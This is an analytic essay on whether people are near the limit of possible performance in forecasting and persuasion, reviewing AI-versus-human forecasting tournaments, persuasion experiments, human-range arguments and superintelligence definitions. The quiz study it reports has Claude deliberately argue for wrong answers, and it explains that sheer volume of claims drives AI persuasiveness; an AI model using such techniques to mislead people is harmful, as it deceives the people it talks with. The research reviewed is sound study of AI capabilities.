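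The cup is also open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, although Preseen's AI came third in spring. The September result is good evidence that the best AIs are no longer far behind strong human forecasters, but weak evidence that they are ahead.

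### What would a tie mean?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far because no test has shown a clear lead for AI. But the tie between professionals and bots doesn't show that either has reached the task optimum. Any given information supports only one best probability for each event, so if both teams had the same information and were at the optimum, they would give the same forecasts.

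In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, calculated from the published interval. On an evenly balanced question, 18 points is roughly the difference between forecasting 50% and forecasting 60%.

This disagreement gives a minimum for the headroom. If two forecasters say a and b, the Brier score of their average forecast is better than the average of their two scores by exactly

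(a − b)² / 4

Two equally accurate teams whose forecasts usually differ by ten percentage points could each improve their Brier score by 0.1²/4, or 0.0025, by averaging their forecasts. So it is possible to forecast at least slightly better than the professionals do. The possible improvement could be many times larger, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that 0.0025 is not meaningful.

AI forecasters still have flaws, which suggests they can improve further. "Telling the Future" reports that they can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes too sure of their reasoning. If they match the best human forecasters despite these flaws, fixing the flaws should put them ahead, unless the flaws hardly affect their scores.

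Only a growing AI lead would refute the prediction. Alexander estimated in mid-2026 that AIs were gaining 0.9 points a month on a Metaculus scale. At that rate they would gain about 11 points in a year, which a comparison like the one in spring would easily detect. A lead of one point would be much harder to confirm. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a margin of error of 3.6 points either way. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons of the same size.

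The two most recent results can't show whether the gains have stopped. The bots' score rose by one point between spring and summer, give or take about seven points. That is consistent with a plateau, but if the scales are comparable, it is also consistent with the 3.6-point rise expected from four months of Alexander's trend.

People are also getting more help from AI, and top forecasters already use it to find information and check their analysis, according to Telling the Future. If this makes professionals better, AIs might never build a lead over them, even if unaided people fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human teams "simple automated tools", but a chatbot that reads hundreds of articles and suggests a probability is not a simple tool.

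### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander guesses that there is a 70% chance that AIs will go far beyond the best human forecasters, and a 30% chance that they will level off at or slightly above the best humans' level. On his scale, someone who always guesses 50% scores −20, the average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters score 30, professionals score 35, and someone who knows every outcome in advance scores 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50.

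He then takes three past improvements and considers how well AI would forecast if it beat people by as much. As an example, he imagines that a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and he estimates the average probability the AI would give it.

| Improvement used as a guide | Estimated limit | AI's average forecast | AI's Brier score on such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a simple model to a prediction market | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
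| From professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| From human chess champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

The Brier scores assume that the AI is perfectly calibrated and that half of such events happen, so the market would score 0.25. Even at 85, the AI usually couldn't say with confidence what will happen. It would still be useful, because someone who looks up a market probability often has a fair idea of the answer and wants to know whether it is nearer 55% or 75%.

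Alexander calls much of this "napkin math", and the estimates depend heavily on some weak numbers. He says he got the limit of 56 by converting the 3% to 6% gains of the 2010 markets to his scale, but he doesn't show how. A 6% cut in root mean squared error is about a 12% cut in the Brier score, which would take professionals from about 0.12 to about 0.106. If the scale is roughly linear between professionals and a perfect score, 0.106 corresponds to only 43. He does say the scale is slightly curved, but a slight curve would hardly account for the difference.

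The limit of 65 relies on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which puts it at 50, or 15 points above professionals. Adding the same gap again gives 65. But one reader of Alexander's draft thought 40 was more realistic in messy conditions, which would put Samotsvety only five points above professionals and the limit at 45.

Alexander bases his limit of 85 on chess. He assumes that top players are three pawns short of perfect play, and that this is three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster. He treats that smaller gap as equivalent to Samotsvety's lead over professionals. If Samotsvety is at 50, adding three times its lead gives 95, but if it is at 40, the same method gives 55. Handicaps are an unreliable measure even in chess. Chess players can also see the whole board, and the game has no element of chance, so their distance from perfect play doesn't show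 how much of an election depends on chance.

All three estimates assume that the next improvement will be as large as an earlier one, and none measures irreducible error. They do show that forecasts wouldn't have to be miraculous to be much better than those of today's professionals.

### Questions that the tests leave out

The tests cover questions that resolve within months, because researchers and gamblers don't want to wait decades for an answer. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge over AI on questions that take years to resolve. Nobody can check this yet, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

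No one knows how irreducible error grows as forecasts look further ahead. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they outweigh everything else. Political events may behave the same way. But Alexander suggests that some long-range questions have very little irreducible error. For example, whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend mainly on facts about technology and economics that a sufficiently clever forecaster could work out now. On such questions, people could be far from the task optimum even if they are close to it when forecasting next month's election.

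Forecasts about AI suggest that both people and machines can forecast much less accurately than is possible. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, according to a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. In mid-2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. These misses may share one cause, in which case they count as one large mistake and could be bad luck. But if forecasters keep missing in the same direction, someone who noticed the pattern could make better forecasts from the same information.

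Conditional forecasts are another gap. A government may want to know how likely a recession is if it raises taxes and if it doesn't, but forecasters can be scored only on the policy it chooses. AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Researchers there told Alexander that AIs were probably still behind top superforecasters, though they had no up-to-date measurement.

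Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. For example, a recession may be more likely if the opposition wins the next election only because a weak economy helps the opposition to win. To study this, the Institute is having AIs forecast events in *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can go back to a saved game, change one decision, and play it again as often as they like, which they can't do with a real election. Researchers could also use the replays to estimate how often each outcome happens, calculate the score of an ideal forecaster, and see how far people and AIs fall short of it.

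## Are people near the limit in persuasion?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name persuasion, alongside forecasting, as a skill in which people are already close to the limit. But their prediction is narrower than that. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that condition because people often lose nothing by agreeing with someone. They discuss an earlier test of language models in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI, while others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity anyway, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either result shows whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

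Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The evidence now favours Altman on ordinary persuasion by text, but the narrower prediction is harder to judge.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data, though the paper is still a preprint. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supported the work.

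In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader by text chat, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AIs, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuader's effect is how much further opinions moved in the intended direction than in the control group. A typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.

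The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses, and the researchers also paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

| Persuader | Effect on opinions (points out of 100) | Points behind the AI |
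|---|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 | – |
| Championship debaters | about 8 | 6.0 |
| Championship debaters after coaching | about 10 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's 13.9 is its average over the first two experiments. It scored about 12.8 in the third, which tested the canvassers. The effects for the debaters are approximate because they are the AI's average minus the debaters' shortfall.

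Laypeople did worse than the debaters, though probably not by much. Human persuaders overall had an average effect of 7.3 points among participants who later answered a follow-up survey. Both groups of debaters were above that average, so the laypeople, including the tournament winners, probably had an effect of about six or seven points.

Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

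These results apply to strangers who chose to take part in paid surveys. The AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups, but people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently. Experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than debaters, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than any stranger.

### How much do human persuaders differ?

If champions are only a point or two better than ordinary people, talent and training may add little in this kind of conversation. Persuaders within the same group also seem to have differed little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that their true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, and found no individual who was more persuasive than the AI.

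We can use that estimate to guess roughly how persuasive an exceptional person might be. If effects follow a normal distribution, the best of a million people should be 4.86 standard deviations, or 3.4 points, above the mean. The best of a million championship debaters would score about 11.3, and the best of a million coached ones about 13.2, slightly below the AI's 13.9.

But the guess depends heavily on the estimated spread of 0.7 points. The true spread is hard to measure, because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment and people's opinions shift for many reasons unrelated to the persuader. If it were two points, the best of a million uncoached debaters would score about 17.6 and easily beat the AI.

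The small gap between laypeople and champions therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are near a limit, but only a limit on what people can do in a text chat. On some prediction tasks, experts and novices also did about equally well, and a simple formula beat both. The AI likewise beat both laypeople and champions here, and its score shows that the best possible result is at least 13.9 points, well above what any human group achieved.

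Debaters may also have had the wrong kind of practice, since they train to win over judges in a formal contest rather than to change a stranger's mind by text message. Before the first experiment, they held about five practice conversations each but never learned how far they had moved anyone's opinion. The tournament winners had learned only whether they got through each round.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

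The second experiment gave debaters the feedback they had lacked. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have said at important moments. Their shortfall shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The researchers didn't randomly assign debaters to coaching, so other causes may explain part of the improvement. Still, the improvement suggests that the debaters had not been at their practical ceiling the first time.

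In the same experiment, the researchers also limited some of the AIs to roughly the message length and reply time of the debaters in the first experiment, who had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds to reply. Without these limits, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, to about the level of the coached debaters.

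Hackenburg writes in a summary for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that the gap between the AI and the debaters "disappeared entirely" when the AI was held to human speed and length. That is true of the coached debaters. Uncoached debaters had been 6.0 points behind the full-speed AI, so the slowed AI may still have been about two points ahead of them, although this compares results from separate experiments.

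Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it provides. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in their persuasive effects. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

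This evidence is strong but partly indirect. The experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. It also didn't vary the number of claims separately, and long, detailed messages may differ from short ones in other ways that affect persuasion. People who relied on something other than facts, such as stories or careful listening, held 71% of the human conversations. They did no better than people who relied on facts, and the AI's advantage over the non-fact group was also 6.0 points.

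A much older AI had already performed close to the level of experienced debaters in formal debates. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the speakers were. The AI won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters gave it higher marks than people for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same marks for how convincing its arguments were.

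With only 100 debates, the AI's true win rate could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 61%. Each person debated it only about five times, so the exact ranking means little. The raters also judged who argued better, not how much anyone changed a listener's mind.

### Does writing faster count as persuading better?

No one could type as fast as the AI wrote. At 60 words a minute, a 294-word message takes almost five minutes, so six would take nearly half an hour, twice as long as the typical conversation. Typing speed counts as a human limit here, just as hand speed does in solving a Rubik's Cube. If the measure is how far opinions move, the AI exceeded the best people tested.

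The AI only tied with coached debaters when speed and length were equal, so we can't conclude that it understands people better or finds better arguments. The result also gives little support to the idea that AI can find words no human would have thought of.

Speed is still a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they expected it to matter in few real tasks, but it mattered a lot in text chat. They gave limited patience as an example of a minor human limitation that might deserve some allowance in persuasion, and slow typing might be another. But the AI's effect was about three-quarters larger than the debaters', which is hard to call minor.

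Narayanan and Kapoor would have a better reply if simple tools could close the gap between people and AI. Their prediction about forecasting allowed for teams and simple tools, and they said they were making the same prediction about persuasion. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people couldn't start typing while they waited for an answer. A real campaign could give its staff prepared replies to paste in, or have several people work together to answer one voter. Nobody has tested a team like this against AI.

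The typing limit would also disappear if people could talk. The AI's six messages of 294 words, spread over 14 minutes, come to about 126 words a minute, slightly slower than ordinary speech. A well-prepared canvasser on the telephone could say roughly as much, though she would also have to let the other person speak. Voice or video might help people in other ways, such as by building trust, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

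### Do larger models persuade better?

Persuasion seems to improve only slowly as AI models grow. Hackenburg also led an earlier study, published in *Science* in December 2025, that tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* Huge models had a "relatively tiny" advantage over small ones, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive* (2025).

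A flat curve for model size doesn't show that persuasion itself has levelled off. Hackenburg says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that extra training can make very small models as persuasive as massive ones, so persuasiveness can rise a good deal without the model getting any larger.

Newer models don't always persuade better, either. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the strongest persuaders in the 2026 experiments. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 in the same group behind them.

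A better reason to expect diminishing returns is that persuasive effects in the study rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Roughly tripling the claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, so gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the same number of words per claim, that is over 5,000 words, which would take most people more than 20 minutes to read. If the pattern holds that far, people's reading speed would soon limit this kind of persuasion more than the AI's writing speed would. An AI that chose its information better might still become more persuasive without writing more.

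### A pound for charity

Participants in the first three experiments gave up nothing by changing an opinion on a survey, so those experiments don't meet the condition about self-interest. The fourth came closer, because participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser, chose how much of it to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

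Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. When participants received another pound to divide about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

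Donors did end up with less money than if they had refused. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a test with a £20 bonus at stake, arguing that people often donate voluntarily, and this test put only £1 at stake. They are right that someone who gives 40 pence to a children's charity may be doing what she wants. The result shows that the AI's advantage extends from opinions to a small action, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to do something she would later regret.

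The amount of money at stake was also small by fundraising standards, since the firm's earlier campaigns had raised an average of about £36 per donor. The canvassers' skills may matter more when they ask for that much, particularly if they meet the donor in person.

### Losing money on a quiz

An experiment with lower-profile persuaders comes closer to meeting the condition. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A persuader chatted with each quiz taker and tried to steer them towards one of two possible answers, sometimes the wrong one. The persuader was either a human, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

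People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. With a persuader, their scores were

| The persuader argued for | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| The wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with about eight when human persuaders did. A second AI, DeepSeek v3, was also more persuasive than people when arguing for wrong answers, but not overall. That comparison is weaker because it used human results from the earlier experiment.

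Quiz takers who followed bad advice lost money, so they did act against their own interest, though they didn't know it. Narayanan and Kapoor might object that deceiving someone about a trivia question is very different from persuading her to take a serious risk. But most victims of fraud also believe they are helping themselves, so a prediction that left out deception would cover few of the cases people worry about.

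The bigger weakness is that the human persuaders were ordinary online participants, whereas the prediction is about trained humans. The debaters and canvassers in the 2026 experiments were trained, but they only asked people to change an opinion or give up pennies. No experiment described here has compared trained persuaders with AI when the people being persuaded could lose something that mattered to them, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve one with large losses. Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have published a reply to the 2026 results. Their narrow prediction is still open, but their broader claim that people are near the limit in persuasion looks wrong, at least for text.

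Claude's advantage in the quiz also shrank with repetition. At first, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders' advice. The gap narrowed by about one point with each further question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

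This protection depends on people noticing that the advice is bad, and in the policy conversations they mostly didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants thought the persuader had made things up. Quiz takers sometimes knew the answer already, but someone deciding on an unfamiliar investment or medical treatment may have no prior knowledge to check the advice against.

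## Does the spread of human ability show how much lies above it?

In persuasion by text, champions were only slightly better than ordinary people, yet AI easily beat both. In chess, champions are about 2,000 Elo points above beginners, and the best programs are far above champions. Some writers on AI nevertheless try to estimate how far AI can exceed people from how much people differ from one another, or from how quickly AI goes from matching ordinary people to matching the best.

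### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known argument of this kind in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that we picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because we deal socially only with minds in that range. He draws a longer line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, with the last two very close together, and that continues far to the right.

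Yudkowsky's main reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ at most by what he calls "engine tweaks". The difference between the village idiot's brain and a chimpanzee's is far larger. Yudkowsky adds that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, so even Einstein was doing physics with a brain badly suited to it. People have trillions of synapses but must concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

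The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky's line shows how much brain designs differ, but Hofstadter may have been thinking of what the brains can do. A small change in design can make a large difference to performance, just as one wrong character can stop a long program from running.

The anatomy also doesn't show how far the line extends beyond humans. Yudkowsky illustrated that part with imaginary minds from science fiction, such as a brain the size of Jupiter, and admitted that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. His multiplication example is better evidence, because a pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person, but it only shows how far human ability can be exceeded in arithmetic.

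People often also conclude from the diagram that AI will get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he was wrong about how long this would take. He didn't withdraw his claim about how much lies above Einstein, and the two claims need separate evidence.

### How much do people differ?

*The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. It cites a 1957 study in which the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the contestants scored zero and someone scored 100. The page also notes that the fastest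 runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their bodies have nearly the same design.

Some of these figures exaggerate the differences in ability. Suppose one researcher is 1.8 times as good as another at each of four steps: finding a problem, solving it, writing up the result and getting it published. If the advantages multiply, she will publish about 10.5 times as much (1.8⁴). The Putnam scores have a floor effect, because the test is too hard to separate the weaker contestants. AI Impacts also says it isn't clear how much of the variation comes from general mental ability and how much from learning. The student who came to recall 79 digits improved more than tenfold through learning alone.

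Even if the human range is as wide as AI Impacts believes, its width shows only how much room there is below the best people. AI Impacts says explicitly that its page doesn't address how far intelligence can exceed the human level.

A wide range of human ability can have almost any amount of room above it. In checkers, beginners had no chance against Marion Tinsley, but he played almost perfectly, so there was little room to do better. The range for recalling digits is also wide, from about seven to the record of 547, but a cheap computer can store billions.

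### Why people would differ anyway

In a 2015 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace calls the argument from near-identical brains only "superficially plausible". The group's main objection is genetic. Every child has some mutations that neither parent had, and a few are harmful. Natural selection removes harmful mutations only if people who carry more of them leave fewer children. If some of these mutations impair the brain, they accumulate until selection removes them as fast as new ones appear. Even then, people carry different numbers of them, so they differ in ability.

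For example, suppose each child has one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and each such mutation reduces its carrier's number of children by 1%. A mutation then survives for about 100 generations on average, so a typical person carries about 100 of them, and chance gives most people between 80 and 120. These numbers depend on how often mutations occur and how strongly selection acts against them, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would vary whether improving the brain was easy or almost impossible, so AI Impacts concludes that we can't infer much from the variation.

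The same example shows that the spread of ability is a poor guide to how much lies above it. The standard deviation is 10 mutations, so someone with none would be 10 standard deviations better than average if the effects simply add up. If each mutation reduced the number of children by only 0.1%, a typical person would carry 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32, and someone with none would be 32 standard deviations above average. Nobody has observed such a person, and the effects may not simply add up. But two populations with the same bell curve of test scores could differ threefold in how much the same brain design could improve.

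The mutation argument also weakens the claim that AI must cross the human range quickly because human brains are so alike. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A brain-dead person's brain may have nearly the same structure as a healthy one, yet nobody would conclude that an AI with the abilities of a brain-dead person is close to having those of a healthy one.

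We would learn more if we knew why people differ in ability. For example, if people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, AI Impacts would expect larger artificial systems to become much smarter too.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

AI Impacts also estimated how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people (the crossing time). Its first estimates were about 40 years for chess and checkers and about 25 for Go. It later revised the checkers and chess estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and Grace (2020) revised the Go estimate in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

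| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |

The dates are rough. The starting point for chess comes from a diagram that gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800, apparently without a source. The end point is the year a program's rating first passed the human record. If we instead stop at 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov, the crossing took 40 years.

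For other tasks, nobody recorded when machines played like beginners. Researchers tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. The paper therefore starts its count in 1997, when the program Loki was already better than the average player at limit hold'em, and ends it 18 years later in 2015, when Cepheus became practically unbeatable. But Polaris had already beaten professionals in 2008, so those 18 years include progress above the human range, towards perfect play.

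Machines have crossed some ranges much faster. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that they took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game *StarCraft*, and only three years to cross the human range in recognising images. These cases count against the idea that AI always gets from mediocre to excellent almost at once. But most of the slow cases are games, and AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently.

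### Placing people on a scale made for AI

Today's AI systems do many tasks, so researchers have tried to measure their progress on all of them together. A single benchmark is little help over several years, because weak models all score close to zero and strong ones soon run into a ceiling effect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore combined many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their statistical model gives each AI a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicts

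score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, an AI one point above that should score 73%, and one three points above it 95%. Two AIs that never took the same test can then be compared through the tests they did take.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) added people to this scale. It treated each group of people like another AI model and calculated the group's capability from its published benchmark scores.

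| Group | Capability | When leading AIs reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Skilled generalists are educated people working outside their own field, and most domain experts have or are studying for a PhD in the subject. The dates come from a straight line fitted to the leading models' scores, which rose by about 0.8 points a year. If that continues, AI will have gone from the average person's level to that of the top performers in just under five years.

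The human scores are much less reliable than the precise dates suggest. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, incentives and rules about tools. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of experts scored 81% and another 70%. The skilled generalists' score on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, comes from one computer science student.

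The top performers' level is based on two scores, both 90%. One came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who took the same MATH problems, and the other from the best player on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. The Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the forecast, but that interval doesn't include uncertainty about the top performers' level. At 0.8 points a year, an error of half a point in that level would shift the date by about seven months. Two scores of 90% are also far from enough to show the best that people can do in science and technology.

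The Lab also had to leave out eight of its 38 benchmarks, including common-sense tests and visual puzzles that are easy for people but used to be hard for AI. When it included them, average people appeared more capable than domain experts, mainly because crowd workers had taken most of the easy tests and experts most of the hard ones. The Lab warns that reaching expert level on the remaining tests doesn't mean an AI can replace experts at work, where problems are less clearly defined and take longer.

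By the end of August 2026, the Lab had replaced its single scale with separate scales for different skills. It estimated that leading AIs were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, partly because the tests reward knowing facts from a whole field. In long computer tasks, they were only about level with skilled generalists. In abstract puzzles, they were below experts but would pass top performers in mid-2028 if the trend continued. Four of the Lab's ten runs of the model placed the human groups differently, which moved some dates by months or years. The Lab had also reclassified the Olympiad medallist as a domain expert, which shows how loosely the data define a "top performer".

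### Does a fast crossing mean there is a lot of room above?

If AI passes from average people to the best in five years, it is tempting to conclude that the human range must be a small part of a much longer scale, as in Yudkowsky's diagram. But for steady progress,

crossing time = width of the human range / speed of progress

and headroom doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year on some test, average people score 100 and the human record is 130. AI will cross the range in three years whether the task optimum is 131 or 1,000. It would then reach the optimum about five weeks later in the first case and 87 years later in the second.

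Image recognition resembles the first case. In the ImageNet challenge, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner level at 19% errors, the median for five people who tried the task. The better of two trained annotators made 5.1% errors. The best program made 15.3% errors in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015, so in three years the best programs went from slightly better than the median beginner to slightly better than the better annotator.

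The trained annotator's error rate on ImageNet was 5.1%, so no program could have beaten it by more than 5.1 percentage points, and wrong or ambiguous labels on some photographs put part of that margin out of reach. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) showed crowd workers the images that a program had supposedly got wrong, together with its five guesses, and asked whether any of the guesses was right. When a guess counted as right if at least four out of five workers accepted it, the program's error rate fell to 1.37%. The paper called ImageNet "(almost) solved" and said this was why progress had slowed. Crowd workers may have accepted some wrong guesses, particularly for similar breeds of dog, so the true error rate was probably somewhat higher.

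Progress lasted longer on a stricter version of the test that counts only the first guess. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) corrected many of the labels and still found an error rate of about 9% in the best models, though human raters judged some of those answers to be right as well. By 2024, models had over 95% accuracy on improved labels, according to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024).

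The trained annotator wasn't at the human limit either. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the annotators practised on a few hundred images, and it gives an "optimistic" estimate of 2.4% for the human error rate, based on 204 images. If people can do that well, there was even less room above human performance than the 5.1% suggests, and programs took longer than three years to cross the human range.

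Chess shows that AI can take a long time to cross the human range and still have a lot of room to improve above it. The best program on the Swedish computer rating list was rated 2902 in 2006, slightly above the human record, and the best in July 2020 was rated 3558. At those ratings, the 2006 program would be expected to score only about two points in a hundred games against the 2020 one. Programs gained about 43 Elo points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. The early ratings are unreliable, but there is no sign that progress slowed as programs passed the world champion.

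Progress after AI passes the human record is therefore much better evidence of headroom than how quickly AI reached that record. But it shows only the minimum headroom, and progress can slow for reasons other than nearing a limit, such as faulty labels in a test or researchers losing interest. The width of the human range can't replace this evidence, so a claim that AI could exceed people by several times that range needs other support for the "several". In forecasting, AIs went from well behind professionals to level with them in little more than a year, and they could still either stop there or go far beyond.

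## How do people estimate how far AI could exceed human experts?

The most detailed estimates of superhuman AI use the width of the human range as their unit, although that width doesn't show how much room there is above it. Other people add up AI's advantages in speed, memory and number of copies, or argue only that nothing would make AI stop at the human level. All of these answers depend heavily on assumptions about where the limits are.

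### Two more gaps above the best

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far better at it than people. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the stages. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the job of the best human researcher, but 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is also better than the best human researcher, by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one. "Artificial superintelligence" meets a similar standard on every cognitive task, with the gap measured between the median and best professionals in the whole field.

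"Twice the gap" could mean two things. Suppose the median researcher produces 1 unit of work and the best produces 10. If the gap is the difference of 9 units, adding twice the gap to the best researcher's output gives 28. If the gap is a factor of 10, multiplying the best researcher's output by that factor twice gives 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare logarithms, so their gaps multiply.

| Best researcher, as a multiple of the median | After two more gaps, if gaps add | After two more gaps, if gaps multiply |
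|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 3.25 | 7.75 | 34 |
| 10 | 28 | 1,000 |

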